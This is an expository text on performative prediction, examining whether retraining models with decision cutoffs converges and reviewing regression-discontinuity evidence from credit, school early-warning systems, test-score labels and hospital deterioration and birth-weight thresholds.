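In a field experiment in Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues built an app that imitated digital credit applications and rewarded participants if it guessed that they had high incomes. Participants who saw the rule's exact weights tended to change their behavior in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who didn't see the weights often failed to move in the right direction. So people responded to the rule, but not precisely enough to produce a spike.

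### Retraining when some people don't respond

Jagadeesan and colleagues consider models that each apply a single cutoff to a single score, and they measure loss as the share of wrong decisions. In this setting, a stable cutoff exists if everyone responds perfectly, but they show that it disappears as soon as any fraction of people, chosen at random, never change their features.

Suppose that applicants are more likely than not to repay if their original score is at least 600, and that those who respond to the cutoff can raise their scores by up to 40 points. The bank's cutoff is 630. Applicants who respond and started between 590 and 630 are now at exactly 630, and most of them will repay. The only people left between 600 and 630 are those who don't respond, and most of them would repay too. In the current data, lowering the cutoff to 600 would add only this group, so retraining lowers it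 to 600.

Once 600 is the cutoff, applicants from 560 upwards move to 600, and most of these newcomers default. The bank must then raise the cutoff again, until the people at the cutoff are good risks and the gap below it makes a lower cutoff look attractive. In a simulation with 100,000 people, retraining converged when everyone responded to the cutoff, but the cutoff swung widely when almost everyone did.

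The problem comes from the loss rather than a discontinuity in D(θ), since the same paper contains a version in which the map is Lipschitz and there is still no stable cutoff. The share of wrong decisions is neither smooth nor strongly convex in the cutoff, so the classical theorem wouldn't apply whether or not the map is Lipschitz.

### A spike in the data is not a jump in the map

The distribution of applicants under one model can have a spike even though the map from models to distributions is smooth. A small change in the cutoff moves the spike a small distance, so the Wasserstein-1 distance between the old and new distributions, which measures how far probability moves, is also small.

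Suppose that original scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and everyone within 0.2 below the cutoff moves up to it. A fifth of the population then has exactly the same score. If the cutoff rises by a small amount δ, nearly all of these people move up by δ, which adds about 0.2δ to the distance between the two score distributions. The rest, a share δ of the population, are now too far below the cutoff to move up, so they keep their original scores, about 0.2 below the old cutoff. This adds about another 0.2δ, for a total of about 0.4δ, so ε is 0.4.

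But the same map has no finite Lipschitz constant under total variation, because a fifth of the population changes its exact score no matter how small δ is.

The response stays smooth in this example because few people are on the verge of giving up at any given cutoff. Jagadeesan and colleagues also construct an example where many people are. Original scores are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, but moving from x up to a cutoff θ costs θ² − x², and acceptance is worth 1. At a cutoff of 1, nobody's cost exceeds the value of acceptance, so everyone can move. If the cutoff rises to 1.01, the lowest 14 percent give up and return to their original scores, almost a full unit lower. If it rises to only 1.0001, 1.4 percent give up. The share shrinks to zero as the rise does, so the map doesn't jump, but the share shrinks too slowly for any finite ε to work. This happens because people with original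 scores near 0 all face almost the same cost, so they give up at almost the same cutoff. The sensitivity now depends on the density of people's costs near the value of acceptance, rather than the density of scores near the cutoff.

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model called *noisy response* to describe imperfect responses like those in Kenya. Each person aims at the true cutoff plus an individual error drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Some overshoot and others fall short, which fills the gap and removes the spike. The map then becomes Lipschitz in total variation, with a constant of at most 1/(2σ). In the paper's simulation, retraining also swings much less when some people don't respond.

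This kind of smoothness doesn't necessarily make the feedback weak. If scores can differ by at most 1, the result also implies a Wasserstein constant of at most 1/(2σ). With σ = 0.1 this bound is 5, far too large to guarantee convergence when β equals γ. The bound is probably loose, since ε was only 0.4 in the evenly spread example even without noise. But a developer who wants the classical guarantee would need a better estimate than the general theorem gives.

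Simulations tend to avoid the problem by making people respond to the score rather than the decision. In Valdrighi and colleagues' lending simulation, the bank accepts applicants whose predicted repayment probability is at least 0.5. But applicants' credit scores change in proportion to that probability, so the scores of applicants at 0.49 and 0.51 change by almost the same amount. The cutoff determines which outcomes the bank sees but does not affect the applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues call this an approximation and note that few researchers have studied responses to the decision itself.

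In their survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an alternative from Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel in which applicants change their features only if the bank rejects them. Rejected applicants copy some of the features of other, randomly chosen applicants. With a sharp cutoff, two models that reject the same people produce the same data, so the difference between two distributions again depends on how many decisions differ between the two models. The bound is the same except that the greatest distance between two applicants' features replaces Δ.

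Outcomes can jump at a cutoff even when the distribution of features is smooth. Restaurants may be no more common just above a Yelp threshold than just below it, yet the extra half star still brings in more customers. The absence of bunching makes this effect easier to measure, because restaurants on the two sides are then likely to be similar in other respects. Anderson and Magruder relied on this similarity when they used regression discontinuity to estimate the effect of the ratings.

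## Evidence from education

Researchers have measured the jump at a cutoff in several school systems, including one where a trained model produces the scores.

### How regression discontinuity works

Suppose a school gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 0.5. These students may graduate less often than the others even if the help works well, because the school chose them for being at risk. Simply comparing the two groups' graduation rates would then make the help look harmful.

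Regression discontinuity, the method behind the search-ad and Yelp estimates, avoids this problem by comparing students just below the cutoff with students just above it. A student at 0.499 and a student at 0.501 are almost alike, but only the first gets help. If students just below the cutoff graduate more often, the help is the likely reason.

Few students are exactly at the cutoff, so researchers use everyone within some distance h of it, called the bandwidth. They fit one straight line to the outcomes below the cutoff and another to the outcomes above it:

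y = a + Δ·B + b(s − τ) + c(s − τ)·B.

Here s is the score, and B is 1 for students below the cutoff τ and 0 for the rest. The slopes b and c let graduation rise with the score at a different rate on each side. At s = τ only a and Δ remain, so Δ is the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. If the line for students below the cutoff reaches 58 percent at τ and the line for the rest reaches 50 percent, the estimated effect of the help is 8 percentage points.

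A wider bandwidth includes more students, which reduces random error. But the true relation may be curved, and the error from treating it as straight grows with the square of the bandwidth.

The method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff and that nobody can place a particular student on one side of it. If teachers could raise their favorite students' scores past the cutoff, the students just above it would differ from those just below. Researchers therefore check whether scores bunch on one side of the cutoff and whether students on the two sides have similar backgrounds.

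The result applies only to people near the cutoff. This is usually a drawback, since a school also wants to know whether help works for the students who need it most. But it suits the sensitivity assumption, because these are the people whose treatment switches when the model changes slightly. The bunching check would also reveal any large group of students with the same score. If researchers find no such group, they have evidence that the distribution map doesn't jump, at least near the model in use.

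### Wisconsin's dropout predictions

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to a statewide early-warning system. Wisconsin launched the system in 2012 to predict, at the start of each school year, whether students in grades 5 to 8 would graduate from high school on time. The study covers the eighth-grade predictions for about 215,000 students in four cohorts. School counselors mainly used these predictions to decide which new ninth graders to look at first.

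The model was an ensemble that included random forests and boosted decision trees. It used more than 40 features, including test scores, attendance, family income and school size. School staff could see each student's predicted probability of graduating and a risk label. To assign the label, the system calculated an upper and a lower score by adding an error margin to the prediction and subtracting the same margin from it. The margin was about 0.03 for nearly every student.

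- If the upper score was below 0.785, the label was high risk.
- If the lower score was above 0.785, the label was low risk.
- Otherwise, the label was moderate risk.

The single threshold of 0.785 therefore created two cutoffs, at predictions of about 0.755 and 0.815. Each year about 11 percent of students got the high-risk label and 6 percent got the moderate-risk label. The state recommended, but did not require, that schools help high-risk students first. This help could be anything from counseling to tutoring.

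Perdomo, Britton and colleagues compared students whose upper or lower score was within 0.01 of the threshold. They included only districts whose staff logged on to the system at least once a year, because a label can't have an effect if nobody looks at it. They repeated the analysis with half and twice the bandwidth.

| Change of label | Bandwidth | Effect on on-time graduation (points) | 95% interval | Students |
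|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 0.005 | +5.7 | −4.0 to 15.5 | 952 |
| Moderate to high risk | 0.01 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |
| Moderate to high risk | 0.02 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 | 3,461 |
| Low to moderate risk | 0.005 | +3.0 | about −4 to 10 | 1,390 |
| Low to moderate risk | 0.01 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |
| Low to moderate risk | 0.02 | +1.9 | −1.7 to 5.5 | 5,264 |

(The paper prints the upper end of the fourth interval as 1 point, which is below the estimate itself. The table gives the interval that the reported p-value implies.)

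All six estimates are positive, as expected if a worse label brings more help. A high-risk prediction would then be self-negating, which is what the state wanted. But the interval around each estimate includes zero, and Perdomo, Britton and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may have had no effect. A narrower 75 percent interval for the main estimate, from 0.8 to 8.7 points, excludes zero. This is weak evidence, because a quarter of such intervals would exclude zero even if the label did nothing.

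The study started with 215,000 students, but the main estimate depends on only 1,888 of them. With a sample that size, the true effect would have to be nearly 10 points to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. An estimate of 4.8 points would be significant only with about twice as many students. Doubling the bandwidth adds almost that many but halves the estimate. The difference between the two estimates may be due to chance, but it's a reason not to treat 5 points as established. Among girls, the estimated effect of the high-risk label was almost exactly zero, with an interval from −10 to 10 points.

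The researchers also looked for effects that a comparison at the cutoffs would miss. They trained one model on the original features and another on those features plus the old system's score and label. If the predictions had changed outcomes, the second model should have been more accurate, but both had a squared loss of 0.052. This test may have little power. In any one year the old score was a fixed function of the features, so it added information only because the state's model differed from year to year.

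### How the study became evidence of a jump

In their paper on online algorithms, Farina and Perdomo cite the Wisconsin study as their real-world example of a response to a cutoff. They write that it empirically shows a "discontinuous jump" in the likelihood of graduation when the prediction falls below the cutoff. Their paper leaves out the uncertainty stressed in the earlier Wisconsin study, which Perdomo also co-wrote. The Wisconsin data are compatible with both no jump and a jump of 10 points.

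The later paper expresses the jump as an inequality:

Pr[y = 1 | f_θ(x) > τ] ≪ Pr[y = 1 | f_θ(x) ≤ τ].

Here y = 1 means that the student graduates, and ≪ means "much less than". As written, the inequality compares all students above the cutoff with all students below it, and it implies that students with better predictions graduate far less often. The opposite is true in Wisconsin, where about 97 percent of low-risk students graduate on time, compared with 83 percent of moderate-risk students and under 70 percent of high-risk students.

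The inequality makes sense only at the cutoff, where it compares students just above it with students just below. Even there, "much less" overstates an estimated difference of 4.8 points in a group where most students graduate anyway.

### How far a small model change would move the graduation rate

If the estimates are exactly right and each label changes a student's chances, the effect on the whole state depends on how many students change labels, as in the flip-share bound.

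About 6 percent of all students have the moderate label, which covers a range of predictions about 0.06 wide, so each 0.01 of score in that range contains about 1 percent of students. The 1,888 students in the main comparison give a lower estimate. They come from a band of scores 0.02 wide and make up 0.9 percent of 215,000, or about 0.4 percent for each 0.01. This estimate is too low because the 1,888 include only students in districts that logged on, while the 215,000 include everyone.

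Now suppose that a new model lowers every predicted probability of graduating by 0.01. About 1 percent of students move from moderate to high risk, and another 1 percent move from low to moderate. The following is a rough estimate from the published figures, not a result of the study:

0.01 × 4.8 + 0.01 × 2.2 = 0.07 percentage points.

Wisconsin has about 65,000 students per grade, so about 45 more students in each grade would graduate on time. At the upper ends of both intervals, the increase would be 0.19 points, or about 120 students. The estimate assumes that every district responds as strongly as those that log on, and that schools can help the newly labeled students without taking help away from others. Both assumptions probably make the estimate too high.

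The graduation rate therefore moves by about 0.07 times the change in predictions, or 0.19 times at the upper ends. If retraining only raised or lowered all predictions together, this ratio would have to exceed 1 for the predictions to cycle. The effects of Wisconsin's cutoffs seem far too small for that. There is also no sign in the scores of a jump in the distribution map. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues found no bunching near either cutoff, and students on the two sides had similar attendance and backgrounds.

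However, they propose improving the system by dropping individual features and choosing students by school and district characteristics, which could create real jumps. Among the 11 percent of students that such a model ranks lowest, 68 percent graduate, compared with 61 percent for a model that uses all the features. They argue that help that raises graduation rates by 5 percentage points would do as much good in either group, and that the simpler model would be cheaper and easier to explain.

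But students with the same school and district characteristics would all get the same score, so a tiny change in the model could move a whole school across the cutoff. Wisconsin has over 500 high schools, so an average one has about 130 students per grade. Labeling all the students in one such grade high-risk would raise the school's graduation rate by the full 4.8 points and the state's by about 0.01 points.

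### Feedback that arrives years late

Wisconsin had to wait almost five years to learn whether an eighth grader graduated on time, but it trained a new model every year, using the five most recent cohorts whose outcomes it knew. For 2020–21, the state trained the eighth-grade model on data from students who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 through 2015–16.

Scores are available only from 2013–14 onwards, so two of those five cohorts probably had none. On the same schedule, the model for 2022–23 would have been the first trained entirely on students with scores. The state took the system's data offline on October 12, 2023, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Early Warning Systems* page, which adds that the department is evaluating the system's future. By then the feedback loop had barely completed one cycle, and students who got their scores in the fall of 2022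 are not due to graduate until 2027.

Such a delay changes what a cycle looks like. In an earlier example, help raised a school's graduation rate from 40 to 70 percent, and the school helped everyone whenever the prediction was below 0.5. With immediate retraining, every other class went without help. Suppose that the school retrains on Wisconsin's schedule instead, starting with cohorts that had no help:

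| School years | Prediction | Help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.40 | Everyone |
| 6 | 0.46 | Everyone |
| 7 to 14 | Rises from 0.52 to 0.70, then falls back to 0.52 | No one |
| 15 to 20 | 0.46, then 0.40, then 0.46 | Everyone |

In year 6, only one of the five training cohorts has had help. In year 7, two have, which is enough to raise the prediction above the cutoff. The school then withholds help for eight years, because the model keeps learning from students who had it. The full cycle takes 14 years, so an administrator with five years of records might see nothing wrong.

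The basic framework fits this situation poorly because D(θ) depends only on the current model, whereas the data available in Wisconsin in any one year came from several earlier models. The stateful framework of Brown and colleagues fits better.

The delay also makes prediction errors harder to interpret. Wisconsin's scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating on time. Roughly 80 percent of White students with a score of about 0.35 graduated on time, as did the same share of non-White students with a score of about 0.6. Self-negating feedback would cause errors in this direction, because a model trained on students who had no help underestimates how many students graduate when they get help. But a label that raises the graduation rate by about 5 percentage points can't explain gaps of 20 to 45 points, so most of the error must have another cause.

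Perdomo, Britton and colleagues consider the errors harmless for targeting overall, because students with higher scores do graduate more often. They also note that schools working down the list would reach White students before non-White students at equal risk. If the scores had been corrected and the cutoff kept at 0.785, many moderate-risk students would have moved into the low-risk group, because moderate-risk students graduate at a rate of 83 percent. The state had chosen that cutoff to balance the number of students in each group, and it might well have moved it to keep that balance. The system would then have worked more like a program with limited places, where raising everyone's score does not change who gets a place.

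### Cutoffs on test scores

Of the school studies described here, only the Wisconsin one involves a trained predictive model. The others use test scores, which aren't retrained on outcomes, so they can't show whether retraining converges. They do show how large a jump at a threshold can be and in which direction it can go.

The clearest evidence of a large jump comes from New York's Regents exams. To graduate, students had to pass exams in five core subjects, usually with a score of at least 65 out of 100 by the end of the 2000s. Teachers at the students' own schools graded the exams. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examined 1.6 million exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. Teachers inflated about 44 percent of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short of a cutoff, or about 6 percent of all exams.

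Regression discontinuity would have been misleading here because teachers had lifted some students just above the cutoff, and they may have favored good students who had a bad day. Dee and colleagues used a grading reform instead. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-scoring exams that had just missed a cutoff, and by 2013 teachers from other schools graded all of the city's exams. The share of near-miss scores that teachers inflated fell from more than 60 percent in June 2010 to less than 20 percent a year later, and to about zero by June 2013.

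The researchers then compared two groups before and after the reform: students who scored in the range where teachers had inflated grades, and students who scored well above it. Graduation in the affected range fell by 4.6 percentage points relative to the trend among higher scorers. The reform had lowered the pass rate in that range by about 27 points, so losing a pass lowered a student's probability of graduating by an estimated 16.7 points (standard error 2.1).

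This jump is more than three times the Wisconsin estimate and clearly different from zero, though it is partly true by definition because students must pass the exams to graduate. Even so, most students on the margin ended up with the same result either way. About half of those who failed because of the reform retook the exam, passed it and graduated. Some students benefited from failing, since having a score inflated made students about 10 percentage points less likely to complete the coursework for an advanced diploma, probably because they never went back to learn the basic material properly. This last estimate is much less precise.

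The effect on the citywide graduation rate was far smaller. Dee and colleagues estimate that without inflated scores, the rate in their sample would have been 75.6 percent instead of 76.6 percent, a difference of about 1,000 students a year. The citywide effect was only 1 point, compared with 17 points for an individual, because teachers had lifted only about 6 percent of students over the cutoff. This estimate is for ending the practice completely, not for slightly changing the rule.

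The teachers also blurred the cutoff, since a student who deserved a 63 might pass or fail depending on the school and the grader. In some schools teachers inflated about a quarter of near-miss scores, and in others more than half. Counselors who use their own judgment about a risk score could blur its cutoff in the same way, which would make the population's response smoother than if they followed the official rule strictly.

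A cutoff can matter even when it has no official consequences. Massachusetts gives students their state test scores along with a label of Warning (or Failing), Needs Improvement, Proficient or Advanced. The label adds no information to the score. *How Performance Information Affects Human-Capital Investment Decisions* (Papay, Murnane and Willett, 2011) used regression discontinuity to study how the labels on math tests affected low-income students in urban schools.

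Tenth graders who just earned the Advanced label were 5.1 percentage points more likely to enroll in college than those who just missed it. The effect was concentrated among students who had said before the test that they didn't plan to attend a four-year college. Their enrollment rose from about 39 to 49 percent. Among eighth graders, receiving the label Needs Improvement instead of Warning raised college enrollment by 2.1 percentage points, an effect just short of statistical significance. The Proficient label made no difference in either grade, and neither did the Advanced label in eighth grade.

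This evidence is only suggestive. Only one of these five main comparisons is significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.024), and it would not pass the 1 percent level that a simple correction for five comparisons requires. The result for students without college plans is stronger (p = 0.010) and fits the theory that students who are unsure of their abilities react most to a label.

If the effect is real, these labels are self-fulfilling, because students who are told they are strong go on to do what strong students do. Wisconsin, by contrast, showed its high-risk label to school staff so that they would prevent the predicted outcome. The same prediction could therefore raise or lower a student's chances depending on who sees it. Papay and colleagues warn that when a cutoff determines both a label and some form of help, regression discontinuity measures the two effects together. This makes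 it hard to judge the help alone, but the distribution map depends on the combined effect, because a new model would change both the label and the help.

Extra support can also fail to help students near the cutoff. *Evaluation of Response to Intervention Practices for Elementary School Reading* (Balu, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) examined 146 elementary schools in 13 states that used fall screening tests to decide which children needed extra reading support. First graders whom schools assigned to support because they scored just below the cutoff read worse in the spring than similar children who scored just above it. The Institute of Education Sciences, the federal agency that commissioned the study, reports no significant effect in grades 2 and 3. It suggests that schools may have picked the wrong children or given them the wrong kind of support.

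The cutoff didn't fully determine who got extra support here either. Most children just below it got the support, but not all, and 45 percent of the schools gave some support to first graders at every reading level. The study therefore measured the effect of being assigned to support, which is also the effect changing the cutoff would have.

Balu and colleagues cite 27 earlier studies of reading support, which suggest that well-run small groups can improve specific reading skills, especially in first grade. Both findings can be true, because support may help children who are far behind but not those who are almost on track.

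Suppose these schools replaced the screening test with a model trained to predict which first graders will read poorly. For children near the cutoff, a prediction of poor reading would be self-fulfilling, because the school would respond with support that made them read worse. Retraining could settle on a model that keeps sending these children to this support, and their poor reading scores in the spring would seem to confirm the model's predictions.

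## Evidence from medicine

Doctors make many decisions by comparing a number with a cutoff. The number may be a plain measurement, a total of points or a model's prediction, and what we can learn from a study about the sensitivity assumption depends on which kind it uses.

### Guidelines, alert levels and points

Some guidelines set a risk threshold for offering a drug. The 2023 guideline on cardiovascular disease from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends offering a statin to people whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is at least 10 percent. Doctors estimate that risk with QRISK3, a statistical model that uses age, smoking, cholesterol and other features. The guideline also tells doctors not to rule out a statin for a patient who wants one just because the score is below 10 percent, so the cutoff is not strict.

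If a statin lowers risk by a quarter, the jump at the 10 percent cutoff is 2.5 percentage points. Retraining that only raised or lowered all predictions together could then cycle only if each percentage point of predicted risk around the cutoff contained at least 40 percent of patients, which is hardly possible. A model that fits a separate prediction for each type of patient would have no stable prediction for those with an untreated risk between 10 and 13.3 percent, because treatment lowers their risk below the cutoff. But their predictions would alternate by at most 3.3 points, and the developer would need ten years of records to see each outcome in full.

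Other guidelines use a measurement instead of a prediction. *Health and Economic Impacts of an Early Labor Induction Policy* (2026) studies national guidelines on inducing labor in women who are still pregnant a week after their due date. The advice changes at a body mass index of 35.

Hospitals also set alert levels on scores that a computer updates throughout a patient's stay. One is the Epic Deterioration Index, which the health-records company Epic Systems supplies to hundreds of hospitals. It runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a higher risk that the patient will get worse. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, uses a green alert up to 30, a yellow one from 31 to 59 and a red one from 60, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Stanford Hospital sends its alert at 65. Because their thresholds differ, the two institutions would produce different data from the same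 model, and a sensitivity constant measured at one would not apply at the other.

Points-based scores are older and simpler. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2). Nurses give a patient up to 3 points for each of several vital signs, such as pulse and breathing rate, and add up the points. A total of 5 triggers an urgent review, and a total of 7 triggers an emergency response. Because totals are whole numbers, every patient with a total of 5 is exactly on the cutoff for urgent review, and raising that cutoff to 6 would remove the review for all of them at once.

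Whether such a score satisfies the sensitivity assumption depends on which other scores the developer allows. If all the points must be whole numbers, two different scores are at least 1 apart in some weight. The outcome data can differ by at most the jump Δ, so ε is at most Δ and the assumption holds. The classical theorem doesn't apply, though, because it requires a convex set of models, which would have to include fractional weights such as 2.5. If the developer does allow fractions, lowering one weight even slightly, say from 1 to 0.999, moves every patient with that sign and a total of 5 below the cutoff. Because the reduction can be arbitrarily small, no finite ε satisfies the assumption. The hospital follows the same routine in both cases. In practice the question rarely comes up, since the Royal College of Physicians published the score in 2012 and has revised it only once, in 2017.

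### The birth-weight line

Farina and Perdomo cite a 2021 study by the economists Chyn, Gold and Hastings as their medical example of a jump in outcomes. It covers newborns who weigh about 1,500 grams. Doctors classify those below 1,500 grams as having very low birth weight, and many hospitals give them more intensive care.

Chyn, Gold and Hastings used regression discontinuity on administrative records from Rhode Island. Children just below the birth-weight cutoff received more intensive care in the hospital and later did better than children just above it. Their test scores in elementary and middle school were 0.34 standard deviations higher, they were 17.1 percentage points more likely to enroll in college, and the state had spent $66,997 less on them through social programs by age 14. This is notable because lighter babies usually do worse. Daysal, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) also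 found better health and higher test scores among children below the cutoff in Denmark, in *Spillover Effects of Early-Life Medical Interventions*.

Douglas Almond and three colleagues had used the same 1,500-gram birth weight cutoff in 2010 to study infant deaths among US births from 1983 to 2002. First-year mortality was about 1 percentage point lower just below the cutoff than just above it, where it was 5.5 percent.

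Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2010), in *Running and Jumping Variables in RD Designs*, objected that this difference could come from the hospitals' scales. Hospitals with cheaper scales tend to record round weights, in hundreds of grams or whole ounces, and their patients are poorer and less healthy on average. The definition requires a weight strictly below 1,500 grams, so newborns recorded at exactly 1,500 grams or at 53 ounces (1,503 grams) count as above the line. The group just above the line therefore contains a surplus of less healthy babies, which would make the group below look better even if the extra care did nothing.

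To test this, Barreca and colleagues repeated the analysis at every multiple of 100 grams from 1,000 to 3,000. Being just below the cutoff seemed to save lives at nearly all of these weights, although most have no medical meaning. With a narrow bandwidth, all 84 estimates, for four measures of mortality at 21 cutoffs, showed lower mortality just below the cutoff. When they dropped all babies with round weights, the estimated effect at 1,500 grams was very close to zero.

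The usual check for bunching missed the problem because these data have spikes at every round weight, not just on one side of the cutoff.

Almond, Doyle and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Hospital Heterogeneity in Measuring Marginal Returns to Medical Care*, replied that their estimates shrink but remain large when they leave out newborns near the line. The estimates hardly change in hospitals they class as low-quality, where they find most of the effect. This answers part of the objection, but the two sides leave out different newborns, and an effect that is most robust in one group of hospitals is weaker evidence than one that is robust in all of them. The dispute is about how much the extra care below the line affects mortality, not whether newborns there receive it.

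These studies can show that outcomes jump at a cutoff. Even a perfect estimate of that jump would not show how the data change when a model changes, because birth weight, like a test score, is a measurement, not a model that is retrained.

The rounded weights do provide some evidence on how a whole population would respond to a change in the rule. In the sample within 85 grams of the line, 2 percent of newborns have a recorded weight of exactly 1,500 grams, more than three times what an even spread would give. If hospitals changed their rule from "below 1,500 grams" to "1,500 grams or less", it would cover all of these babies at once. If this lowered each baby's risk of death by 1 percentage point, mortality in the sample would fall by 0.02 percentage points in a single step. So the rounding that weakens the evidence for a jump in each baby's outcome would also make the population's mortality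 change abruptly, though by a tiny amount.

### A deployed score with a cutoff

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) examines a cutoff on the output of a predictive model, which the birth-weight studies lack. The model is the Epic Deterioration Index, a logistic regression that uses 31 clinical measures and produces a new score every 15 minutes. Four general medical units at Stanford introduced alerts based on the index during 2021. When a patient's score reached 65, the patient's nurse and physician received an alert asking them to meet, go through a checklist and consider preventive action, but they did not have to take any specific action.

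The study covers 9,938 patients, but the main comparison uses only the 963 whose highest score was within 7 points of the cutoff.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the alert (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Any of these events or death in the hospital | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |
| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
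| Death in the hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |
| First outcome, among patients whose scores staff didn't see | +2.7 | −3.7 to 9.1 |

As a check, the last row shows outcomes from before the alerts began and from other units, where the computer calculated the same scores without sending alerts. Those outcomes show no clear break at 65, so the cutoff doesn't seem to separate two different kinds of patients. Gallo and colleagues also found no bunching of scores around the cutoff and no break there in patients' ages or other illnesses.

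The evidence is still modest. The main interval nearly includes zero, and does include it when the comparison covers more than 9 points on each side, although the estimate is negative at every bandwidth tested. Rapid response calls and transfers also depend partly on staff decisions, and a team that has just met to discuss a patient may manage a problem on the ward that it would otherwise have passed on. The study shows no sign of fewer deaths, but it had so few patients that it could easily have missed a real reduction.

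The second row matters more than the first for retraining. Epic built the index to predict all four events, including death, so a developer who refitted it would use the same four events as the outcome. The estimated jump in that row is 7.0 points, and its interval includes zero.

We can use these figures to estimate how the whole population would respond to a small change in the model. The 963 patients come from a band 14 points wide and make up 9.7 percent of the total, or about 0.7 percent per point. Raising every score by 1 point would therefore trigger alerts for about 7 more patients per 1,000. If alerts lower these patients' risk by 10.4 percentage points, that would prevent about 7 events per 10,000 patients, or 14 at the upper end of the interval. This response is gradual, and the absence of bunching suggests that no large group would cross the threshold together. However, deterioration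 scores aren't probabilities, so we can't use the figures to determine whether retraining would converge.

The calculation also counts only patients who gain or lose an alert. A typical four-day stay has nearly 400 scores, and a patient who is getting steadily worse will pass 65 under almost any version of the model. For that patient, a small change in the model moves the alert slightly earlier or later, which adds to the response but spreads it over time.

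Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* (2026) describes a larger study of the same index, which compared 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals before and after RWJBarnabas Health introduced the system. The highest alert goes to a rapid response team of critical care staff, who come to the bedside. Deaths fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent, while rapid response activations rose from 25.3 to 37.5 percent of hospital stays.

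A before-and-after comparison can't separate the alert's effect from the effects of other changes, including the staff training that came with it. The odds of death fell by 24 percent in the raw figures but by 18 percent after the researchers adjusted for the patients' risk, so part of the drop came from later patients being less ill. The study also doesn't measure a jump at the cutoff.

The direction of feedback may depend on who receives the alert, as with the labels in schools. At Stanford, the alert went to the patient's own team and seems to have made the predicted events less likely. In New Jersey, it went to the rapid response team, whose activation is one of the events the index predicts. A high score there may well be self-fulfilling in the data, even if fewer patients die. A developer who retrained the index on those records would find that its warnings came true more often than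 before, partly because the hospital responded to them.

Kaiser Permanente Northern California's Transitions Program uses a cutoff at discharge to offer 30 days of extra support to patients with a medium or high predicted risk of returning to the hospital. *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* (2021) examined more than 1.5 million admissions between 2010 and 2018. After the program began, 80,424 of 411,507 patients, about a fifth, had scores high enough to qualify. The program lowered the risk of readmission by 10 percent in relative terms without increasing deaths, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Predictive model paired with case management reduced rate of readmitted hospital patients*. If 20 percent of patients near the cutoff would otherwise return, this is a jump of 2 percentage points at the cutoff, much smaller than the Stanford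 estimate.

### Retraining on patients who received treatment

None of these studies followed a score through retraining. Stanford, for instance, checked Epic's model on its own patients and then used it unchanged. The case that retraining does harm therefore rests on reasoning about what a model would learn.

*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert et al., 2019) argues that the better a model and its intervention work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. The patients who benefit are those the model marked as high-risk, so its correct warnings later look like false alarms. If a developer then refits the model, it will associate these patients' features with low risk, the same mistake as in the influenza example of Liley and colleagues.

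The damage can spread to patients who never had the treatment. Suppose a model adds the same fixed amount of risk for rapid breathing and for low blood pressure, and staff treat anyone whose predicted risk is at least 0.4. A quarter of patients have neither sign, a quarter have only rapid breathing, a quarter have only low blood pressure, and a quarter have both. Treatment lowers risk from 0.5 to 0.2 for patients with both signs.

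| Patient's signs | Original prediction and untreated risk | Actual risk after alerts begin | Prediction after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.175 |
| Rapid breathing only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.225 |
| Low blood pressure only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.225 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.275 |

Only patients with both signs received treatment, but their good results lower the weight of each sign from 0.2 to 0.05. The refitted model now underestimates the risk of patients with one sign, whose care never changed, and overestimates the risk of those with neither. No prediction reaches 0.4, so the alerts stop and the risk of patients with both signs returns to 0.5. A more flexible model that fits the combination of signs separately would avoid the errors for the other patients, but it would still predict 0.2 for patients with both signs, so the alerts would also stop.

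Ordinary monitoring would encourage this mistake. Developers often measure how well a model ranks patients using the probability that a random patient who has the event gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't, with ties counting half. This probability is 0.5 for a model that ranks no better than chance and 1 for a perfect model. In this example, it is 0.68 for the original model before anyone acts on its predictions and 0.55 afterwards, so the model looks nearly worthless even though the treatment is working.

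Comparisons between competing scores could suffer in the same way. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024) tested six scores on 362,926 patient encounters. The original NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand, predicted deterioration better than Epic's index. At the moderate- and high-risk thresholds, the share of alerts that were correct was at least 20 percent higher for NEWS. If hospital staff act on one score's alerts and prevent the events it predicts, that score will look worse than one nobody uses. This bias would be hard to correct without a record of who acted on which alert.

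Lenert and colleagues warn that refitting may not be the best response when a model's performance seems to decline. They recommend including treatments in the model and monitoring its performance closely.

### When a poor prognosis leads to less treatment

Doctors sometimes use a prediction to decide who is too ill to benefit from treatment. This reverses the feedback, because withholding treatment makes a bad outcome more likely. Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate this with radiotherapy for cancer in the 2025 journal version of *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so a model gives them a poor prognosis, and doctors may withhold radiation to spare them the side effects. But fast-growing tumors may respond best to radiation.

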